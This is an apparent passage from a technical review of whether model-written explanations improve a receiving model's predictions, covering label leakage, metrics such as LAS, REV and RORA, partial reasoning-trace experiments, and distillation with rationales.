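Dhaini and colleagues tested explanations on ordinary text, without a citation network, and with a wider range of models. They used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, split equally among the three labels, and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset. Each claim comes with sentences of medical evidence that support it, refute it or do not settle it. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model) wrote a one-sentence explanation for each item, with and without human examples in the prompt.

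Four of the receivers were small models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The researchers trained them on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest, with explanations in both parts, and repeated this five times so that every item served once as a test. The other three receivers were GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, which got the explanation in a prompt and no training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the explanations added or removed, averaged over the receivers in each group. The ranges cover the four explainers and both kinds of prompt. (The figures for human explanations follow from the paper's other comparisons.)

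| Explanations | Trained receivers | Prompted receivers |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, generated | +8.3 to +19.4 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| e-SNLI, human | +29.0 | +15.5 |
| HealthFC, generated | +3.7 to +7.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |
| HealthFC, human | +2.7 | −9.0 |

The trained receivers improved with explanations from every explainer. Among the generated explanations, GPT-4o mini's were the best on e-SNLI and Llama 3's on HealthFC. Human explanations were clearly better than generated ones on e-SNLI, by 10 to 21 points. On HealthFC the generated ones scored one to four points higher, but the standard deviations were between three and six points, so this is weak evidence that they were better.

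Reading explanations mostly did not improve the prompted models' accuracy. On e-SNLI, all eight sets of generated explanations lowered their average accuracy. On HealthFC, only Llama 3's explanations raised it, by 1.4 points when Llama 3 had seen human examples and by 5.2 when it had not. Even with human explanations, GPT-4o mini and Qwen each lost around ten points on HealthFC, and only Llama improved. The models did not consistently do best with explanations from their own model family. GPT-4o mini and Llama both did best with GPT-4o mini's explanations on e-SNLI and with Llama 3's on HealthFC.

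Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the prompted models had never learned to use the explanations, and that the logical sentences of e-SNLI conflicted with the models' own reasoning. The first suggestion fits the results from TAPE, where DeBERTa was nearly useless until it was trained on the task. The second is less convincing, because human explanations on e-SNLI use the same kind of logic and raised the prompted models' accuracy by 15 points.

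The instructions to the explainers may also be partly responsible. For e-SNLI, the explainers were instructed to write a sentence that "directly connects the premise to the hypothesis", without hinting at the label. If the premise and hypothesis have little to do with each other, such a sentence could make them look more closely related than they are. The receiver's prompt then included an instruction to use the explanation. Unlike a prompted receiver, a trained one could learn to allow for this distortion. This is only a guess, but one could test it by checking whether the prompted models wrongly chose "entailment" more often after reading the explanations.

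A more serious problem with the gains is that the instructions also gave the explainers the correct label, for test items as well as training items, so the limit set by the data processing inequality does not apply. Telling an explainer not to reveal the label doesn't fully solve this, because the explainer may still write differently about contradictions than about entailments, and a trained receiver can pick up the difference. The trained receivers also saw fewer than 700 examples of each task, so they had more room to improve than a fully trained model would. The 19-point gain is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a new patient, because the explainer would not be given the diagnosis.

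### Explanations for tables of data

In *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification*, Shi, Gu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to help the smaller Llama 2 7B classify rows of a table, such as a bank's customer records. They tested four tasks, including credit ratings and heart disease. For each task, GPT-3.5 received 100 labelled examples and named the five features that mattered most for each label. For a loan, these might include the state of the applicant's checking account and the purpose of the loan. Llama 2 then received four of the examples with their explanations in its prompt and had to classify a new case.

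A list of features is hardly free text, so calling it an "explanation" stretches the word. But the experiment avoids the problem with Dhaini and colleagues' design. The explainer received the labels of the old cases but never received the new case, so it could not reveal the new case's label.

Shi and colleagues used the explanations both to show Llama 2 what mattered in each example and to choose examples that resembled the new case in the features that mattered. They then removed these uses one at a time. With well-chosen examples, putting the explanations in the prompt raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 65.1%. With random examples, average accuracy rose only from 53.9% to 56.9%, and accuracy on heart disease fell from 60.6% to 56.6%. An explanation of an old case seems to help mainly when the old case is similar to the new one, which agrees with Hase and Bansal's condition that retrieved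 explanations must be relevant.

Much of the average gain comes from one task, predicting from a bank's marketing records whether a customer would open a deposit account. The explanations raised Llama 2's accuracy on this task from 40.3%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, to 55.3%, slightly above it. On the task of predicting people's incomes, where Llama 2's accuracy was already 66.0%, the explanations added 1.5 points.

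### Does the content matter?

Any extra text might change a receiving model's answers, so some researchers also test explanations taken from other items. Dhaini and colleagues report that random explanations gave worse results than the real ones, but they give no figures. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar test with DeBERTa and T5-11B, two older models that had been trained with explanations. Both classified texts more accurately with human-written or model-written explanations than with random ones.

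These results show that the content of the explanations affected the receivers' predictions, but not that the real explanations helped. A receiver that has learned to rely on explanations may make more errors when given a random one. If random explanations lower accuracy by ten points and real ones leave it unchanged, the real ones will look ten points better. A fairer test would include irrelevant explanations in the receiver's training from the start, so that it can learn to ignore them.

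*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* comes close to this. Its largest experiment predicts whether users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, will click on a live stream. Half the records are clicks, so guessing would get 50%. One model, Qwen3-30B, is both explainer and receiver. It studies past records, writes a description of what leads to a click, uses it to make predictions, and revises it after checking its mistakes. The first version linked clicks partly to expensive phones. The first revision dropped this condition and relied more on how often the user had clicked before, which raised accuracy on 1,000 held-out records from 66.8% to 74.7%.

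| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction only, one pass | 65.0% |
| Repeated training, irrelevant explanation of the same length | 71.1% |
| Repeated training, real explanation, no revision of the instructions for writing it | 75.1% |
| Full system | 77.1% |

The full system beat the version with irrelevant explanations by six points, so the content of the explanations mattered. The version with irrelevant explanations beat prediction alone by another six points, but we can't say how much of that came from the extra text, because the prediction-only version also went without the repeated training. A reader who compared only the full system with prediction alone would credit the explanations with twelve points, twice what the better control supports.

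The explanations here are also closer to a learned rule than to a comment on a single case, because the model derived them from the labels of many earlier records. They can therefore contain information that is not in the new record. A specialized click-prediction model, which learned from the same kinds of features without writing explanations, reached 76.1%. The explanations raised a general language model from below that score to one point above it.

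The same paper shows that accuracy can fall without the repeated checking. On another task, predicting which customers would leave a bank, GPT-4o was right 90.3% of the time with no explanation and 92.1% with the full system. When it wrote its explanation and made its predictions in a single pass, accuracy fell to 73.6%. On the Kuaishou data, a single pass with some revision had raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.9%. One difference is that GPT-4o was already accurate on the bank task, so a bad explanation could lower its accuracy much further.

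## How much of the gain comes from giving away the answer?

A classifier that copies an answer out of an explanation can improve without using any of the reasons. Measuring how often this happens requires an exact definition of label leakage, and the usual one comes from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). An explanation e leaks if a receiver that sees only e, and not the input x, correctly predicts the explainer's answer ŷ.

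By this definition, an explanation can leak without stating the answer. The explanation that lists our patient's symptoms never uses the word "shock", but it leaks to any receiver that can identify shock from those symptoms. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in Rajani and colleagues' dataset, where only 58% of them contain the correct answer. Many of the other leaking explanations presumably imply the answer, but some probably count as leaking only because the receiver guessed correctly. On yes-or-no questions, guessing alone would make about half of all completely uninformative explanations count as leaking.

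### Explanations written with the correct answer in view

Leakage is worst when the explainer has seen the correct label. Suppose we give the explainer 1,000 old patient notes, each with its diagnosis. It writes "her organs are getting too little blood" for the patients in shock and "her circulation is holding up" for the others. A receiver can learn which phrase means shock and get every diagnosis right.

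For a new patient, the explainer has to choose between the phrases by itself. If it chooses correctly for 75% of patients, a receiver that relies on the phrases will also be right for 75%. The perfect score in the experiment only showed that the explainer could pass on a label we had given it.

Explainers tend to follow the answer they are given. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that replaces the correct answer in the explainer's prompt with a random wrong one and counts how often the explanation reaches that wrong answer. Explainers that worked from a given answer reached the wrong answer four to five times as often as explainers that had a specially trained prompt instead.

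Giving a model the answer also changes the text it writes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the correct answer. Qwen3-8B stated the answer within the first 5% of the trace on 42% of the problems when it had been given the answer, and on 13% when it had not. All of these traces end with the correct answer, so the two kinds can't be told apart by checking their final answers. Lee and colleagues point out that someone solving a new problem has to search for the answer, and that a trace written towards a known answer leaves out much of that search.

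Some researchers show the explainer the label but forbid it from stating that label. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that requests two to five sentences justifying the correct label without "yes", "no", "true", "false" or any synonym. The explanations may still hint at the label, as with Dhaini and colleagues' similar rule, but this matters less here because the classifier uses them only during training, when the correct labels are available anyway. If the receiver also gets explanations of the test items, hiding the test labels from the explainer is the safe choice, as He and colleagues did with TAPE.

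### Why a good explanation usually leaks

Hase and colleagues think an explanation can leak the answer and still be good. Good reasons normally point to the answer, so a good explanation of why a woman is in shock would normally let a reader guess the diagnosis. People seem to like explanations that leak slightly better. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of the rating was whether a model could predict the answer from the explanation alone. On sentence pairs, explanations that leaked averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02.

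An explainer that has not seen the label can also help just by stating its own answer, as ChatGPT's predictions did on PubMed. A full explanation is worth generating only if the reasons add something to that answer, and researchers have tried to measure how much in several ways.

### Averaging the two groups separately

Hase and colleagues' own measure is *leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS. The receiver's task here is to predict the explainer's answer, right or wrong, and not the truth. They train the small language model T5-Base on inputs and explanations together, randomly leaving out one or the other, so that it can predict from both or from either one. For each item, the gain from the explanation is

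gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where 1[…] is 1 if the receiver predicts ŷ correctly from what stands after the bar, and 0 if it does not. The gain is therefore 1, 0 or −1. A third prediction, from the explanation alone, sorts the items into leaking and non-leaking ones. LAS is the average gain among leaking items plus the average gain among non-leaking items, divided by two.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. Among these, the receiver makes 24 more correct predictions with the explanations than without them, an average gain of 0.30. Among the other 20 it makes one fewer, an average of −0.05. Then

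raw mean = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.23
LAS = ½ × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125

The raw mean is high because most of the explanations leak the answer. LAS is lower because it gives the 20 non-leaking explanations the same total weight as the 80 leaking ones.

The choice of weights can change the conclusion. One of Hase and colleagues' explainers wrote its explanations of sentence pairs without reference to its own answer. T5 predicted 93.7% of this explainer's answers correctly, but the LAS was −15.8 percentage points, mainly because the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead T5. Human explanations scored +4.3.

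One problem with LAS is that a few odd cases can decide the score when most explanations leak. In the example, each non-leaking item counts four times as much as a leaking one. If 97% of explanations leak, as Hase and colleagues estimate for the human-written ones in e-SNLI, each non-leaking item counts about 32 times as much.

The non-leaking group also depends on how well T5 can predict answers from explanations. Three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 items and could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had marked as non-leaking.

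Most seriously, LAS still counts the receiver's gain from copying answers in the leaking group. If we replaced every leaking explanation in the example with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", matching the explainer's choice, the receiver would gain at least as much from that group as before.

### Comparing with an empty restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) start from this last problem in *REV*, asking what an explanation adds beyond a sentence that merely combines the question with the answer. One of their examples is a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator". The combined sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which reveals the answer but gives no reason for it.

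REV is a form of conditional usable information. The baseline is the empty restatement b, where Hewitt and colleagues' version for our patient would have used the note. Two copies of T5-Large learn to predict the answer y, one (g′) from b alone and the other (g) from b and the explanation together. The score for one item is

REV = log g[e, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If the explanation only repeats that mushrooms keep in a refrigerator, both models assign the answer about the same probability, and REV is near zero. If it adds that cold slows decay, REV should be positive. A negative REV means that the explanation lowered the answer's probability.

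Chen, Brahman and colleagues checked REV by having crowdworkers judge explanations for 230 everyday questions from the ECQA dataset. The explanations came from four sources: people, models that were shown the correct answer, models that wrote the explanation after choosing an answer, and models that wrote it before choosing one. REV scores put the four sources in the same order as the crowdworkers' judgments did. LAS scores reversed the last two and were also high for the empty restatements.

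But REV measures how well an explanation supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. On everyday questions, reasoning traces from the older model LaMDA scored higher on average than those from GPT-3, another older model (0.99 versus 0.92), although LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%. The researchers acknowledge that REV does not measure whether the explanation is factually true.

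In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline has a deeper flaw, because it gives away the answer too. If a receiver is certain of the diagnosis after reading "This woman is in shock", it has no uncertainty left for an explanation to remove, so even the best possible explanation would score zero. REV worked better on ECQA because the options there differ from question to question, so the restatement alone doesn't fully determine the label.

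Another oddity is that REV's models receive the restatement but never the original question, so a copy of the question is new information to them. When Jiang and colleagues submitted such a copy as an "explanation", it scored 0.436, compared with 0.284 for human explanations on ECQA.

### Removing the leaked words

Jiang and colleagues' alternative, RORA, keeps the original question as the baseline and tries to make the receiver ignore whatever gives the answer away. Suppose the explanation is "Her blood pressure is low and she passes little urine, so she is in shock." RORA tries to score only the part about blood pressure and urine, in three steps.

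1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues choose a simple one because it can pick up obvious clues such as "is in shock" but can't follow an argument. They then calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset, and flag the words that contribute most.
2. A language model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible label. We now have a version that ends "so she is in shock" and another that ends "so she is not in shock". The true label stays the same in both, so the ending is no longer a reliable clue.
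3. The receiver trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on each. Its log-probability for the correct label, minus that of a model that sees only the question, is the RORA score.

Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but Jiang and colleagues found that models could exploit the gaps. In English, for instance, a gap next to a verb may show that a "not" was removed.

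RORA was tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The human explanations are lists of those facts, and the table compares them with deliberately bad explanations. "Unadjusted" is the RORA calculation without the three steps. Only the order within each column matters, since the measures use different scales.

| Explanation | Unadjusted | LAS | REV | RORA |
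|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Adding the sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") to the facts raises the unadjusted score more than fivefold. The facts are the same, so the whole increase comes from giving away the answer. The addition makes almost no difference to the RORA score, and the answer alone scores close to zero on RORA. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaks the answer, so there are no non-leaking explanations to average.

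RORA's scores also correlated better with crowdworkers' ratings of explanations written by four language models, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV, though 0.36 is still modest. Like REV, RORA does not check facts. If the penalty in the last step is too strong, the receiver ignores the good reasons as well, and every score falls towards zero.

GPT-4's explanations had a RORA score of 0.283, more than twice that of the human facts, but Jiang and colleagues had given GPT-4 the correct answers. RORA can neutralize the words that reveal an answer, but it can't remove the answer's influence on which facts were chosen. A model told that the answer is yes will select facts that support yes. Without the answer, it would sometimes select facts that support the wrong side, and a receiver would gain less than the score suggests.

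### Watching a trace reach its answer

We can avoid most of these difficulties by hiding the correct answer from the explainer and checking how much of its text a receiver needs to get the problem right. A long reasoning trace usually states its conclusion near the end, so a receiver that succeeds only after reading the conclusion is probably copying. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Reasoning that Travels*.

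Their explainers were Qwen3-4B, a version of it specialized for reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b. The four receivers were weaker models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used three kinds of problem:

- AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, many of which depend on specialist knowledge.
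- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about, for example, who lives in which house and owns which phone. The answer is a whole table, and every cell has to be right.

Each explainer wrote one trace per problem. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten pieces of roughly equal length and gave the receiver the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At each stage the receiver worked in one of two ways. Under *forced answering*, the prompt ended the reasoning and continued with words such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is", so the receiver had to answer at once. Under *free generation*, the receiver could continue the reasoning before answering. It made five attempts each time, and its most common answer counted as its final one.

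With the complete trace, the receivers did almost as well as the explainers:

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers alone | 70–84% | 76–83% | 80–96% |
| Receivers alone | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
| Average gap to the explainer, with its complete trace | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |

The partial traces suggest that the receivers only sometimes followed the explainers' reasoning, though these numbers alone might give the impression that they generally did.

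### Copying, continuing and knowing already

Suppose the explainer writes this about our patient: "Compare her pulse with her upper blood pressure figure. The pulse is 118 and the pressure is 86, so the pulse is higher. That suggests shock." A receiver that *copies* needs the last sentence. One that *continues* needs only the first, because it can make the comparison and draw the conclusion itself. One that *already knows* how to interpret the note doesn't need the explanation at all. All three give the right answer after reading the full text.

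On AIME, forced answering was almost entirely copying. Cheng and colleagues looked at cases where the explainer was right and the receiver was right at some stage. In 94.5% of these, the receiver first succeeded at or after the point where the trace stated the correct answer. Copying a number takes little mathematical ability, which would explain why the four receivers did about equally well at each stage, even though the best is nearly three times as accurate as the worst when they work alone.

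When the receivers could continue reasoning, the result was nearly the reverse, and 88.1% of first correct answers came *before* the trace stated the answer. In one problem, the trace reached its answer 70% of the way through. When forced to answer, the receivers succeeded only from that point on, but when they could continue reasoning, several solved the problem from shorter pieces of the trace.

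The two percentages are less comparable than they look. A receiver that has to answer an olympiad-style problem immediately can do little except copy an answer from the trace, so the 94.5% partly reflects that requirement. The 88.1% apparently includes problems that the receiver could have solved without any trace. Repeated attempts also give a receiver more chances to be right by luck, so its first success comes earlier.

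On the other hand, Cheng and colleagues counted the answer as stated as soon as the correct number appeared anywhere in the trace, but a number such as 12 may appear early in an unrelated calculation. Correcting for this would lower the 94.5% and raise the 88.1%.

They therefore looked more closely at 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a trace and then succeeded from a piece that did not yet contain the answer. Another language model sorted these pieces by what they contributed:

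- 235 mainly offered an approach. In a game where players remove one or four tokens, for instance, the trace had only explained how to work out which positions lose.
- 234 contained actual progress. In a problem about three numbers that add up to 300, the trace had already reduced a complicated equation to a simpler one.
- 25 were mixed or unclear.

The labels are rough, since the researchers agreed with only 42 of the 50 they checked. But these cases are the experiment's best evidence that the receivers used the reasoning, because neither copying nor the receivers' own knowledge easily explains them. Lucky attempts could still explain some of them.

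On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer, even under forced answering. The receivers already differed in accuracy before reading any of the trace, and their ranking stayed much the same until near the end, which suggests that their answers depended heavily on prior knowledge. A correct answer by chance is also more likely with ten options than with a thousand possible numbers. For free generation on MMLU-Pro, Cheng and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the effect of the trace from the receiver's own competence.

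On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of first correct answers under forced answering came before the trace had stated the complete solution. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the trace had already stated 82.8% of the correct cells on average when a receiver first succeeded. The receiver could copy most of the table and had only a few cells left to fill in. Under free generation, 77.1% of first correct answers came before the complete solution, and the trace had stated only 37.7% of the cells on average, so the receivers must have worked out much more of the puzzle themselves.

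| First correct answer came before the trace stated the answer | Forced answering | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| Cells already stated at that point (ZebraLogic) | 82.8% | 37.7% |

Stopping the explainer once the receivers can finish a problem could save computation, but in real use we don't know when they are right. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried stopping when all four receivers agreed. On AIME with forced answering, stopping at the first agreement gave an accuracy 11.9 points below the explainer's own. Waiting until the receivers had given the same answer at two stages in a row gave an accuracy 1.5 points above the explainer's, but used 82% of the trace. In 92% of those cases the trace had already stated the correct answer, so the rule mostly detected that the explainer had finished. With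 free generation, the stricter rule used 74% of the trace and lost 0.7 points, though this doesn't count the computation used for the receivers' own reasoning.

### Does copying change which explainer looks best?

Leakage may not matter much for comparing explainers if they all leak the answer to the same degree. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment with twelve explainers and two small receivers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B. The receivers could continue each partial trace for up to 1,024 tokens. Each explainer's score was the receivers' average accuracy over all lengths of partial trace, using only traces that ended in a correct answer.

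The typical trace first stated its answer 87% to 89% of the way through, but about 16% of traces on the mathematics problems did so in the first half. When Roytburg and colleagues removed every partial trace that already contained the answer, most explainers kept roughly the same rank. The exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from first to sixth in mathematics as its score dropped from 0.60 to 0.43. OpenReasoning-32B stayed at 0.58 and moved from second to first. The correlation between the two rankings still averaged 0.84 across the three datasets, so the correlation alone would not have revealed Kimi-K2-Thinking's drop.

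Roytburg and colleagues also gave the receivers traces that ended in a wrong answer. The explainers whose correct traces helped most also tended to leave the receivers most accurate when their traces were wrong, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. This suggests that these explainers didn't score well only because their answers were easy to copy. If they had, the receivers should have copied their wrong answers too and done especially badly with those traces. Accuracy still fell by 33 points on average, perhaps partly because the problems were harder. Some of the receivers' correct answers could also still be copies, since a wrong trace can mention the right answer before rejecting it.

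## Does training on explanations teach a model more than training on answers?

When explanations are used only as training text, the explainer doesn't have to be run on each new patient. Training on explanations often helps, but placing the reasons before the answer can hurt, and some of the benefit can remain even when the reasons are nonsense.

### Two terms in the loss

Suppose a large model writes a reason for each of 1,000 old patient notes, and we train a small model to produce both the diagnosis and the reason. Training reduces a *loss*, which is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, use the sum

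L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

The first term covers the diagnosis and the second covers the words of the reason. The weight λ sets how much the reason counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on answers. A tag at the start of the input determines whether the receiver writes the diagnosis or the reason. For a new patient we use only the diagnosis tag, so the receiver writes no reasons and takes no more compute to run than one trained on answers alone.

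Their explainer was PaLM, an old 540-billion-parameter model, which wrote its reasons without seeing the correct answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a receiver with 220 million parameters. ANLI is a harder set of sentence pairs than e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday life, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
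|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Reason, then answer, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Answer and reason as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training on answers and reasons as separate tasks added between one and six points. Training with reasons on an eighth of e-SNLI beat training on answers alone with the whole dataset, though CommonsenseQA and SVAMP still needed 75% and 80% of their data. A reason such as "area = length × width" states a rule that a small model would otherwise have to infer from many examples. Reasons from a weaker model with 20 billion parameters also helped, but the gain on ANLI fell from 6.0 to 4.6 points.

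### Reasons before the answer and after it

The gains almost vanished when the reason and answer were in a single training text with the reason first. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared both orders by training three small models on three sets of everyday questions. Putting the reason after the answer worked better in all nine combinations. For example, GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA when trained on answers only, 67.2% with reasons first and 70.9% with reasons last.

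The receiver writes its reason after its answer, so the reason cannot influence the answer, and the improvement did not come from reasoning about the new question. Learning to write reasons must have changed the receiver's parameters in a way that also improved its answers.

In medicine, putting the reasons first has done real damage. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a future patient a higher risk than someone who stays free of dementia, so guessing scores 0.5. Across a large grid of training settings, answers-only training averaged 0.734 and reasons-first training 0.604. They then moved the same reasons behind the answer:

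| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Reason, then answer | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Answer, then reason | 0.814 | 0.788 |

A clinical expert rated a sample of the reasons as accurate and true to the records. But the explainer had access to each patient's outcome when it wrote them. The receiver was given these well-chosen reasons before each answer in training, but for a new patient it had to write the reason itself and then rely on it. A plausible explanation of why one person developed dementia may not mention anything that distinguishes that person from people who did not. The best reasons-first model wrongly flagged 86 healthy people, often because it treated smoking or a high body weight as sufficient evidence, compared with 26 for the best answers-only model.

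Lee and colleagues saw that traces written with the answer in view tended to state it early. In mathematics, the receivers picked up this habit and tended to state the answer early on new problems, even though they had not been given it.

Putting the answer before the explanation makes most sense for classification, where the receiver can often judge the case at once. It makes less sense for competition problems, which a receiver can hardly solve by stating the answer and justifying it afterwards.

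### Twelve explanations for every conversation

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained receivers to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three explainers (Amazon's Titan Text Premier, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B) each answered four prompts, with a four-point or five-point scale and with or without examples. Each conversation got twelve scores and twelve explanations for each quality.

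The researchers tried three ways to merge the scores: taking the average, taking the most common score, and having Mixtral read all twelve scores and explanations and choose one. They checked the results on 500 conversations for which two human experts had given identical ratings. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. (The errors are too small for whole-number ratings, so the researchers presumably rescaled them.)

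| | Naturalness | Comprehensiveness | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Average of twelve | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Most common of twelve | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Mixtral's choice | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.044 |

Averaging the scores clearly worked best here, though squared error somewhat favours it because an average can fall between two ratings and avoid large errors. By mean absolute error, using the most common score was slightly better for rating how well text stayed on topic. Mixtral did little better than the best single prompt, or did worse, even though it had the explanations as well as the scores.

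Shah and colleagues therefore used the average scores and had Mixtral summarize the twelve explanations as one. The summary might not match the average score. For example, if half the explanations support a 2 and half support a 4, the average is 3, which none of them supports.

The receiver was a version of Mistral 7B, trained with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It learned from 10,000 conversations from each of six sources, including chatbot logs, questions about Amazon products and film dialogue, with 5,000 others held out for testing. The loss on the test scores was lower with explanations for all three qualities in all six sources.

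After one pass through the training data, explanations had reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for naturalness, 23% for comprehensiveness and 28% for staying on topic. In one setting, naturalness on the question-answering dataset CoQA, explanations did not change the squared error and slightly increased the mean absolute error. Receivers also usually did better with explanations when tested on a source they had not trained on, including in 27 of the 30 combinations for naturalness.

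The test scores in the 18 settings came from the same merged ratings, so these results show how well the receiver imitated its explainers. On the 500 conversations with expert ratings, explanations also reduced the error for naturalness, whichever source the receiver had trained on. But the receivers' errors, from 0.012 to 0.025, are lower than the 0.031 error of the average scores they had learned from. Perhaps training smoothed out errors in those scores, or perhaps the two comparisons use different labels or scales.

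Two results suggest that the receivers were not learning to follow an argument. Explanations cut to 25 to 50 words worked about as well as full ones. Explanations of how confident the explainer was in its score helped about as much as explanations of the score itself.

### Training on nonsense

Shah and colleagues then replaced the words of the explanations with random ones. They did this with a mixture of all six sources and reported squared errors for naturalness on seven test sets: the six sources and the expert-rated conversations. The table shows the average error across the seven sets and how much of the improvement from real explanations each substitute kept.

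| Text that accompanied the score | Squared error | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanation | 0.0124 | 100% |

Two other versions drew common words more often and kept 35% and 37%. Using dictionary words was no better than using no text on three of the test sets.

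The researchers suggest that part of the gain is *regularization*, anything in training that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Their receivers trained only on answers often got worse on the test set after the first pass through the training data, a sign of overfitting, while those trained with explanations stayed stable. Random words could act as noise, much as slightly corrupted images can make an image classifier more robust.

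Only the dictionary words test this idea cleanly. They kept about a fifth of the gain, though that comparison had no margins of error. Words from real explanations, such as "repetitive" or "robotic", still carry information about what matters in the task, and words from explanations of the same score also show which terms go with which ratings. The 45% and 53% are therefore upper limits on what noise contributed, and its real contribution was probably well below them.

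*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. The 400-million-parameter receiver learned to label prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe and then to write a one-sentence reason. An 8-billion-parameter model had written the reasons used for training after seeing the correct labels. The table shows the average of the receiver's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

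| Text after the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason for some other prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not help, so length alone does not explain the gain. The receiver memorized the sentence within a few hundred steps and then had almost nothing left to learn from it. It never learned to predict the reasons borrowed from other prompts, so they contributed to the loss until the end of training. Training on these borrowed reasons preserved about half of the gain, and the other half depended on matching each reason to its prompt.

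Training on reasons for arbitrary other prompts may have helped partly by reducing how strongly the receiver adjusted to each label. When Alderete and colleagues trained on labels alone at half the learning rate, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, about as much as it did with these mismatched reasons. The unpredictable text might have had a similar effect to the lower rate, in which case a better learning rate would provide that part of the gain without any explanations. The researchers did not retrain with real reasons at the lower rate, so the full 4.0-point gain may overstate what explanations add to a well-tuned model. The gain was also only 1.3 points, and not clearly different from zero, when they trained all of the receiver's parameters instead of using LoRA.

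Real reasons had a larger effect on unfamiliar prompts. After training on labels alone, the LoRA-trained receiver wrongly flagged 66% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Adding real reasons lowered this to 29%, while borrowed reasons lowered it to between 41% and 44%.

Word order seems to matter much less than word choice when the reason comes after the answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each reason, GPT-2 scored 69.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 70.9% for intact reasons. A few key words linking the question to the answer worked as well as the whole reason. When the shuffled reasons came before the answer, accuracy fell to 34.6%, since GPT-2 then had to produce a jumble of words and base its answer on it.

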